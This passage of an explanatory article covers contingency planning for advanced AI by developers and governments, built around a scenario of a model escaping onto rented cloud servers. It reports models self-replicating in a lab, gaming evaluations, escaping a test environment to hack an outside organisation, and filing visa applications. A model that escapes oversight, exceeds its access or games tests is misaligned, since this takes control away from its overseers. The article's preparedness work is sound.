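# Contingency planning units for future AI capabilities in AI developers and governments

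## What a contingency planning unit does

A contingency planning unit is a standing group, inside an AI developer or a government, that works out in advance what its institution will do when AI systems become able to do things they cannot do today. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, and their successors. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing working software or finding a flaw in a computer network. Few organisations have a unit with this name. Preparedness teams, foresight offices, resilience departments, AI institutes and temporary task forces each do part of the work.

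A contingency planning unit might have to plan for an unreleased model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto computers rented from a cloud provider and keeps running there. The unit would need to work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency would have to consult, and who has the legal power to make the provider open its records or shut the machines down. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this case because the questions can be answered without a forecast. Planners can suppose that the escape happened this morning and answer them based on the staff and laws that exist today.

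It is less settled whether a model could do this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when given the opportunity. The experimenters had presented the code and weights as the model's own. In February 2026, the report still described a large gap between such demonstrations and a model that could keep itself running in the real world.

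### Scenarios, responses and readiness

The runaway copy is a scenario, a possible future that planners describe to test a plan. Nobody has to believe it will happen. Small changes to it reveal different problems. If the rented machines are in another country, for example, a domestic shutdown order may have no force there. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a more difficult variant, in which a model escapes but then fails to improve itself further, so nobody can tell how serious the emergency is. When Mengesha reviewed frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie capability levels to safeguards, they contained no explicit procedure for that case.

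The unit uses scenarios to develop pre-arranged responses, which are measures whose content, owner and authority are clear before anyone needs them. In the runaway copy scenario, the developer's head of security might call the provider's duty desk, the provider would freeze the account, and a named official would sign an order if the provider refused. The trigger is the observed event or finding that puts the response into effect, such as a log showing the weights leaving the company's network. People often confuse triggers with thresholds. A threshold is a defined level of capability at which some measure falls due, such as tighter security once a model can rent servers without human help in tests. A model can pass a threshold without anything going wrong, and a trigger can occur even when everyone had judged the model to be safely below the threshold.

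The wording of a trigger can determine when a plan comes into force. One possible trigger is "loss of control", which roughly means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that definitions vary widely. Some writers mean a loss of reliable oversight, while others, including Bengio and colleagues, also require that there be no clear path to regaining control. The runaway copy meets the first definition within minutes, but it may not meet the second as long as the cloud provider can still switch it off, which is when the plan would be most useful.

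Loss of control could also happen slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people cede control passively, and it is hard to see what single event would trigger a plan for these cases. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds anywhere for when a loss-of-control incident should start an emergency response.

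A response also needs people who can carry it out. Standing readiness means the staff, contacts, legal powers, money and information flows that an institution maintains between crises. These give it response capacity, which is the ability to act in a crisis, for example by tracing a model or ordering a data centre to disconnect it. A pre-arranged response fails at its first step if nobody at the ministry has the provider's number, or if the law gives the named official no power to sign. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, judges that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. Yet institutions usually improvise. Mengesha and colleagues, drawing on Chatham House's research, cite the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19 as cases where people built the response networks during the crisis.

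### How planning differs from testing and incident response

Developers and public AI institutes already test models, and security teams already handle incidents, which raises the question of what is left for a planning unit to do.

A contingency planning unit works out what its institution would do if a later model's success rate on a task were close to 100%, and how long it would take to get ready. Testing, by contrast, measures what a current model can do. An evaluator gives the model a task, such as opening a cloud account and starting a server, and records how often it succeeds. Incident response starts once harm has begun. Responders contain the damage, find the cause and restore what they can, using whatever plan, powers and contacts they have on the day. The planning unit should have put those in place beforehand.

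A unit that only waited for test results would be taking a risk, because tests can miss things. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Somani and colleagues add that detection rests largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The first report of the runaway copy might well come from a cloud provider. Mengesha argues more broadly that even extremely reliable prevention, on the order of 99% (an illustrative figure), is unlikely to contain everything in a complex system. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves priority for the worst risks, but criticizes safety policies for putting so much into prevention and so little into coordinating a response when it fails.

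Each of the three activities informs the others. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a similar loop for the US government, in which awareness of new capabilities helps officials aim their policies and prepare for incidents, and lessons from incidents correct their initial understanding. In the running example, a test in which a model rents servers under a false identity would give planners reason to work on the escape scenario sooner. While rehearsing it, they might find that the provider has no duty desk at weekends. If a model actually escaped by a route nobody had listed, the responders' account would provide a new scenario and a new test.

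Mengesha proposes to organise this loop across institutions through a public register. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file "if-then" plans for them in advance. Each plan would state the conditions for action, the action and the resources behind it. The authority running the register would compare the plans for gaps and overlaps, and the scenarios would be updated after drills and real incidents. The comparison is the most appealing part, since a developer's plan to "notify the government" achieves little if no agency has filed a plan for handling the notification. However, firms may not file candidly. Mengesha concedes that they resist codified triggers, which reduce their freedom under competitive pressure.

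### Two approaches to planning

Most government planning follows an approach that decision theorists call "predict then act". Officials list the risks, estimate the likelihood and impact of each, multiply the two to rank them, and prepare for those at the top. A one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a £10 billion loss has an expected cost of £100 million a year, so it ranks above a risk with an expected cost of £10 million a year. This is a sensible way to spend money where good records exist, as they do for many ordinary hazards.

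Ranking risks by expected harm works badly when the likelihood is a guess. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a runaway model at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000 (both figures invented), the expected harm differs a thousandfold, and the risk's rank depends on which expert officials asked. Some rankings exclude such risks altogether. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those below a 1-in-100,000-year likelihood. Some forecasts now put the dangers of advanced AI well above that likelihood threshold, so the two-year limit may be the more serious obstacle.

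Their main historical example is pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not anticipate transmission by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19, and the response was worse as a result. This is a good argument against planning for only one version of a threat, but a weaker argument against ranking threats, since officials had ranked the right kind of disaster first. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, see the same pattern in foreign policy. Policymakers could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but they mostly had not planned for the hardest form those trends might take.

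The alternative is "monitor and adapt", in which planners begin with a wide range of futures and look for response capacities that would help in many of them (Mengesha and colleagues do this by rating each capacity against each scenario). They take some steps immediately and hold others in reserve. They also agree on signposts, which are developments that will require them to revise the plan, whereas a trigger requires them to carry it out.

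*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a scale of warning signs that shows what signposts for loss of control could look like. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different deployments, level 4 includes evidence of strategic concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 is a fundamental compromise of the means of control. A government might agree now to revise its plan at level 3 and carry out an emergency response at level 4. Revising the plan at level 5 would be too late, because corrective measures no longer work by then.

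The two approaches can be used together. Britain already supplements its ranking of risks with a separate assessment of what the state can do in a crisis. "If-then" commitments, in which a developer promises a certain safeguard once a model reaches a certain capability, fall in between. The developer decides what it will do without predicting when the capability will arrive, but somebody still has to choose the right capability to watch.

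### Deep uncertainty and the case for rough odds

The argument for monitoring and adapting is that experts' knowledge is limited. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research organisation that developed many of these methods, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes.

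AI seems to meet all of these criteria. On the workings of the system, Mengesha and colleagues note that capabilities can emerge abruptly and that failures are hard to foresee. On probabilities, they report expert timelines that differ by orders of magnitude, while Bengio and colleagues find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, perhaps because AI systems speed up AI research. People who agreed on all of that could still disagree about how much useful innovation to give up for a given reduction in risk. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed.

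A good argument for estimating likelihoods is that governments can't afford to prepare for everything. They have to decide whether the next million goes to flood defences, hospital stocks or a team that prepares for runaway AI models, and even rough likelihoods help with that decision. Planners who refuse to state likelihoods still rely on them implicitly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if planners using their method give every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden weighting, and the method ranks priorities but doesn't divide the budget.

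*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the reply. It graded 19 studies and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. It gave autonomous replication, the capability behind the runaway copy, the lower rating of "speculative", because the only two studies available pointed in opposite directions. It advises regulators with limited resources to give the subject proportionate attention without taking money from work on risks with firmer evidence.

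But evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that assessments may lag behind the newest models and that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into an outside organisation. CNAS researchers described this as the first publicly known incident of its kind. Breaking out of a test is different from self-replication, so the "speculative" grade may still stand, but a budget based on that grade alone would have looked rather small after the incident.

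A planning unit that doesn't know how likely a loss is can still work out how likely it would have to be to justify a measure's cost. A RAND report of October 2025 takes this approach, exploring what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In its simplest form, a measure that costs C a year and would cut a loss of H by a fraction r pays for itself when the yearly chance of the loss exceeds C / (r × H). Suppose a standing response team costs £5 million a year and would halve a £10 billion loss. The break-even chance is then 1 in 1,000. An expert who puts the chance at 1 in 10 and another who puts it at 1 in 500 can both approve the team. A third, who puts it at 1 in 10,000, should vote against it, and the unit then has to address the disagreement about odds.

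So the reply applies most strongly to expensive measures. Some of the most useful preparations cost little. Mengesha and colleagues, for example, suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking the standing contacts with laboratories, vendors and allied regulators. These are close to what RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls "no regret" investments, which are worth making whether or not the new risk appears. A unit can begin on them while people still disagree about the probabilities.

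### Scattered functions

Naming a lead has proved difficult. In November 2025, CNAS recommended that the US government do contingency planning for AI risk scenarios and, separately, that it make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its centre for evaluating models, the lead agency for AI risks. The White House science office and the National Security Council would run a working group to coordinate policy, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was responsible for the incident response playbooks.

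In Britain, the Cabinet Office led the 2026 assessment of national response capacities with help from the Government Office for Science. Yet Mengesha and colleagues found that no body was responsible for working out, across departments, which response capacities AI crises would require. Private firms hold much of the remaining capacity. In the case of the runaway copy, the developer would probably have the earliest evidence and the cloud provider would be able to shut the copy down, but only the government could compel either of them to act.

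## Placing the unit inside an AI developer

A planning unit inside a developer could see the first signs of a runaway copy of a model before anyone else, if the company shows it unreleased models. This is useful only if somebody acts on the unit's warnings. The unit's usefulness therefore depends on who appoints the planners, whom they report to, what they can block and what they can see.

### A dedicated team

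OpenAI has published more detail than most AI developers about a team of this kind. In October 2023 it announced its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team's scope ran from the company's next models to those with AGI-level capabilities (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work). The team's list of risks included autonomous replication. A colleague who advertised the team's vacancies in *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring* added that it would coordinate decisions about which protective measures AGI would require, which is contingency planning under another name.

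The team also had to look for dangers that nobody had listed. It offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best outside ideas about how people might misuse its models, and received hundreds of submissions. The winners included a way to crash planes by accessing radio frequencies and a way to start a financial crisis in a strategically important country.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the team a role in release decisions. Each month the team would send a report on current and forecast risks to the company's leadership, its board, and a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. The advisory group would assess any case for action, and its chair would pass the case to leadership with proposed next steps. The chief executive or a designee would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

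In an example OpenAI worked through, the Preparedness team discovers a much better way of prompting models, updates its projections, and finds that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks within six months. The team asks for a fast-tracked decision, the advisory group accepts the evidence, and the chief executive agrees. The company then stops training the model, months before the capability exists, until it has safeguards that bring the risk down a level. It also tightens security against anyone who might now want to steal the model.

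The team had no veto in this process. Leadership appointed the advisory group's members and chair after consulting the board, and could make decisions without the group. OpenAI said explicitly that the group could not "filibuster". The team's influence came from keeping the scorecard. OpenAI's rules barred the release of any model whose risk stayed above "medium" after safeguards, so a high score blocked release once leadership accepted it. This gave the team a fair amount of power for an advisory body, although leadership could still reject the score.

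The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the advisory group and left final decisions with leadership. It also introduced two reports for each release it covers, one on what the model can do and one on whether the safeguards are good enough. These reports are more useful for decisions about an existing model than for planning two or three models ahead. However, the advisory group can also recommend investments that future models will require.

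### Owners spread across research teams

In August 2026 OpenAI described a more dispersed arrangement. It denied a Financial Times report that it had disbanded its Preparedness team. A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). A month earlier, the company had placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan 2026). Under this structure, a warning about cyberattacks would pass through Jain to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

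Each of these leads should know their own subject very well. But under the 2025 framework none of them could hold back a release, because leadership makes that decision, on the advisory group's recommendation.

The spokesperson's three subjects are also the three that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks most closely. Autonomous replication, one of the original team's four risk areas, is now in a second tier of subjects for further research, so it isn't clear which lead would be responsible for the runaway copy. An escape could begin as a cyberattack or as an accident in self-improvement research. Someone at OpenAI may well have the job, since the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, treats loss of control as a separate risk category. Even so, a cloud provider that found the copy at the weekend would need to know whom to call.

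### Officers, councils and board committees

A developer can also make one named person responsible. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its frontier safety framework, and a Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version of the framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. A red team has early evidence about a model but can't stop its release, so it helps to have an officer who shares in that decision and can act on the evidence. A joint decision gives the officer more than an advisory role, but how much more depends on what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree.

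Google DeepMind uses internal councils of senior staff. A council can bring together researchers, lawyers and policy staff, but its members have other jobs, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it makes decisions or only gives advice. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI developers, could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. They recommended clearer decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and independent audits.

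OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included the head of Preparedness and several other technical heads, so the planners were represented but were also overseeing their own work. The company later turned it into an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. This made the committee more independent of the people whose work it reviews, but gave it less direct access to the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The board is the only body in OpenAI's process that can overrule the chief executive, but it can do so in time only if its members learn about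 a problem that leadership might have played down.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. Meta has published a fuller account of how it identifies risks, but the reviewers want it to add a way to audit whether it follows its own framework. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team behind its Qwen models and the parent company's security team. This division raises the same question about the overall picture as OpenAI's three subject leads.

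### Separate or embedded

The best argument for a separate team is that dangers can span several subjects. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its risk categories were likely to interact. A runaway copy of a model might need hacking skills to get out, persuasion to recruit a human helper and enough autonomy to rent servers. Three subject leads could each report a moderate risk even though the combined risk was serious. Constantin criticized the 2026 arrangement on these grounds, writing that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Jain could combine the findings of the three leads, who all report to her, but she would need staff with the time to do it. Somebody also has to look for dangers outside the existing subjects, which was explicitly part of the original team's job.

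Independence matters too, because a planner inside a research team may have to tell close colleagues, and perhaps a manager, that the model they have spent months on must wait. The planner also tends to get drawn into the next launch, and plans for models that don't exist yet are easy to put off.

Embedded planners can raise design choices early, when changing them takes a day's work. Many useful preparations are choices of this kind, such as what a model learns in training, what its developer logs and whether the model can open network connections during a test. A separate team might discover a problem with one of these choices only in the final evaluation, when fixing it would delay a launch. Even the original Preparedness team had to ask other teams, including security and safety systems, which safeguards they recommended. Researchers may also be more candid with a colleague than with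 someone they regard as an inspector.

Whether a company should embed its planners depends largely on why warnings fail. It should embed them if they hear about problems too late. If they know in time but get overruled, embedding them will make little difference and could make things worse. There is too little public evidence to settle this. According to the Financial Times, the dedicated team still existed when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, so having one did not prevent that failure. But one incident is weak evidence about how many others the team prevented, or whether embedded planners would have noticed the weakness sooner.

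A planning unit's authority comes from the developer's rules about decisions, so the developer has to settle it whether the unit is a separate team or embedded in others. OpenAI's team was separate but had no veto. A company could also embed its planners and still require all of their signatures before a launch.

A sensible compromise is probably to embed the subject experts and keep a small central group that is responsible for forecasts, scenarios and response plans and reports directly to the board. OpenAI's 2023 design was close to this. This arrangement costs more, and the central group can lose touch with the research, but at least someone would be responsible for planning for a runaway copy of a model.

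### A unit shared by several organisations

Every developer would benefit from a good analysis of what to do if a rival's model escaped, but none has much reason to pay for an analysis that helps all of them. In 2023 Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a shared scenario analysis group to fill such gaps. Its main audience would have been organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but the design would also suit a group of developers.

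The group would take one important scenario at a time, work out the best response, and then find out what the organisations involved would actually do. Buhl's examples included strong evidence that human-level AI would arrive within a year, a government takeover of AI development, and a war between the United States and China. The group would compare scenarios to find recurring gaps and recommend ways to close them. It would also run simulation exercises, partly so that people from different organisations could get to know and trust one another before a crisis.

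A companion document, *Scenario analysis group for AI safety strategy*, gives a rough budget for the first year. A director would cost $134,000, and two researchers and an operations specialist would cost $93,000 each. The document lists total staffing as $419,000, although these figures add up to $413,000. Three events for 30 people each, at $900 per person, would add $81,000 and bring the total to about $500,000. According to the document, the staffing estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, and the events estimate is more likely to be too high. Buhl suggested starting with a pilot in which two people would spend a month on one scenario, which would cost about $16,000 in salaries.

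That is cheap by industry standards. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness with base pay of up to $555,000 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*), enough to cover the whole shared group for a year. The break-even calculation from the previous section also favours the group. If the group reduced a $10 billion loss by 1%, it would pay for itself once the yearly chance of that loss passed 1 in 200 (the loss and the 1% are invented).

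The comparison also supports one of Buhl's own objections, that the people best able to run the group would have better options elsewhere. She also worried that the group might find little that was both new and well justified, that busy leaders would not take part, and that sensitive information could leak. She spent roughly 20 hours researching the proposal and described herself as only moderately excited about it. She considered a version aimed at AI developers but ranked it lower, partly because developers are hard to influence.

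Developers would also be reluctant to show a shared industry unit their unreleased models, so it would have to plan for capabilities that one of its members might already have seen. It also could not give its members orders. It would work best as a supplement, writing scenarios and comparing plans while each developer's own unit kept the evidence and the authority. The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, might host such work. OpenAI says it takes feedback from the Forum, where appropriate, when it identifies risks. Planning a joint response would require much more from the Forum's members, since each would have to tell its competitors what it would do in a crisis.

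### How outsiders grade developers' plans

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts then graded each domain from A to F against absolute standards, using their own weights, and the institute averaged their scores.

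| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The last column is the closest to contingency planning for future capabilities, because it includes each company's strategy for AI powerful enough to threaten human survival. It also has the worst grades. Anthropic earned a B for governance and a D+ for existential safety, so a company can have fairly good committees and still lack a convincing plan for them to carry out. The reviewers also complained that the published frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision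 authority. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found four developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Earlier editions reached similar conclusions. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported that all eight companies in the December 2025 index received a D or an F for existential safety. In July 2025 the institute found that none of the companies had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) covered that finding alongside a separate assessment by SaferAI, another non-profit. Anthropic came first in both, with a C+ from the institute and 35 out of 100 from SaferAI.

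Anthropic's overall grade was C+ in all three editions while its models became far more capable. This is some evidence that planning has not kept pace, but the editions are not strictly comparable because the institute added a company and two indicators in 2026.

The lowest grades do not necessarily show poor planning, because the index may partly measure how much a company discloses. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company engaged with that survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence, and a company could decline both and still have a good plan. Mistral objected that the index does not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is reasonable for shutdown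 plans, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. But this makes careful planning before release more important, since the developer can still decide not to release the model.

The index covers nine companies, and Microsoft is not one of them. Its ratings are based on documents and survey answers, and a planning unit can look good in both without having much influence.

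### Signs of real authority

A board member, regulator or job applicant who wants to know whether a unit has real authority could ask the following questions.

- **When does the unit first see a new model?** A good answer is during training, and before the company's own staff begin to use it widely. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use beforehand rather than afterwards.
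- **Can it reach the board without going through its own managers?** A standing monthly report is better than permission to "raise concerns", because a routine report doesn't look like an accusation.
- **Who can overrule it, and do they have to explain why in writing?** The institute recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would help less than it seems while leadership also appoints the group for one-year terms, since it could simply replace members who said no too often.
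- **Who can dismiss its head or cut its budget?** If the executive in charge of launches can do either alone, the unit's independence lasts only until its first serious objection.
- **What has it delayed?** A unit that has never held up a release may have had nothing to object to, but over several years and many models this becomes hard to believe. It should be able to describe at least one case in which a plan changed because of its work.
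- **What can it do at three in the morning?** If the logs show weights leaving the network, somebody on duty has to be able to cut the connection and call the cloud provider without first finding an executive who is awake.
- **Can anyone outside the company check the answers?** OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded outside evaluators, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*. Their value will depend on whether they can watch a disputed decision while it is happening, and whether they can talk about it afterwards.

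## Placing the unit inside a government

A planning unit inside a government can call on police, courts and intelligence agencies, while a developer's unit has no authority outside the company. But the developer's unit may be the first to see a runaway copy of a model, and the government unit will probably hear about it from somebody else, perhaps days late.

How serious this problem is depends partly on where the government puts the unit. The unit needs access to secrets, including both developers' unpublished test results and the state's own intelligence. It needs the legal power to demand a cloud provider's records and have machines shut down, or quick access to someone who has that power. Its staff need enough technical skill to tell from a log whether a model has escaped or a harmless fault has occurred. It also needs to be able to work across departments, since a matter for cyber defenders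 could become one for the foreign ministry within hours. Few existing bodies have all four, so a government has to choose which to start with.

### Britain's three offices

Britain divides the work among three bodies. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on long-term questions, writes scenarios of how AI could develop by 2030. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, in some cases before release. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates departments, keeps the national risk register and led the National Capabilities Assessment, the 2026 review of 23 response capacities.

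If the Institute's testers found that a new model could rent servers and hide copies of itself on them, they would understand the finding better than anyone else in government, but they could not tell the Home Office to prepare for it. The Cabinet Office could call the departments together, but it would need the Institute to explain what they were preparing for. The Government Office for Science could describe where the trend might lead, but it would need somebody with a budget to act on its scenario. The country could therefore have no plan for a runaway copy even if all three did their jobs well.

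This division of labour helps explain why Mengesha and colleagues found nobody in charge of planning for AI crises across departments. A general review does not fill that gap by itself. Many of the 23 capacities should help in an AI crisis, since a hospital without power needs much the same support whatever caused the outage. But somebody still has to check whether the list includes unusual capacities, such as tracing copies of a model across several data centres, and find money for any that are missing.

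The British government normally names a lead department for each major risk, and doing so for AI would be a fairly simple remedy. The science department is the natural candidate because it houses the Institute. However, it has less experience of running emergencies than the Home Office, and a runaway copy would also involve the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

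Legal power is the weakest part of the British arrangement. The Institute sees unreleased models because developers agree to show them. In a serious emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when existing law is not enough. This might cover an order to shut down a British data centre, but officials would have to draft the order and check that the situation met the Act's tests while the model kept copying itself. A planning unit could draft the order in advance, which would take a few weeks of a lawyer's time and would not require agreement on how likely an escape is.

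### American bodies outside the White House

The closest American equivalent to Britain's Institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce also manages a voluntary review process for new models that had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October 2026.

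In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals mainly with AI and cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the government would ask developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is probably long enough to test a model but short for planning. If the tests showed that a model could rent servers under false names, officials would have about four weeks to find out who could make a cloud provider act, unless someone had already worked that out for a hypothetical model.

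The order's most urgent tasks concern the government's own computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a 30-day deadline for the Pentagon to prioritise the cybersecurity of its information systems, and another for the committee that oversees national security systems. These measures should help against a model that attacks government networks, but they do much less about one that hides in a commercial data centre without attacking anyone.

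Congress gave the Pentagon a more forward-looking task in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The act required the Secretary of Defense to establish an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, co-chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must develop policy for AI systems more advanced than any that existed when the act passed, including AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. This is close to contingency planning, but it covers how the armed forces should adopt such systems and handle adversaries who have them. The committee therefore has no obvious responsibility for a copy of an AI system running on a civilian server in the United States. Its senior members also have little time, so the quality of the work will depend on their staff.

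### The White House task force

In autumn 2026 the administration tried to bring these scattered efforts together, starting with a promise from industry. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI of any kind). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes the accord as a one-page voluntary agreement with "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board.

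Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, as is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

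Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day term, which ends around 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure; biological threats and technology that can do harm as well as good; and "model control and accountability". The risk of a runaway copy fits most naturally in the last area. Clayton said Sacks would lead the study.

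Channel NewsAsia's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* sets out who does what:

| Group | Led by | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Michael | Design early warnings and notifications from AI developers to the government |
| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Consult industries such as energy and financial services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Coordinate the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies |
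| Accord working group | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director | See that companies carry out the accord |

Michael's committee is the most important for contingency planning, because a response can't start until somebody reports the problem. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

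The warning was well founded. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their models' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Officials also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

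Companies still need a reason to comply with a reporting standard. The charter reportedly covers whether the law should require developers to report breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The White House account of the first meeting, cited in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, recorded no discussion of new laws or rules. Clayton has said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing by AI companies. Those agencies can punish a company after an incident, but contingency planners need to hear about it while it is happening.

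Companies face a legal gap as well. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, some of which might otherwise break wiretapping rules. As of November, the Act was due to expire in December. Without its protections, a cloud provider's lawyers might well hesitate to let engineers search customers' traffic for a runaway copy of an AI.

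#### The accord in practice

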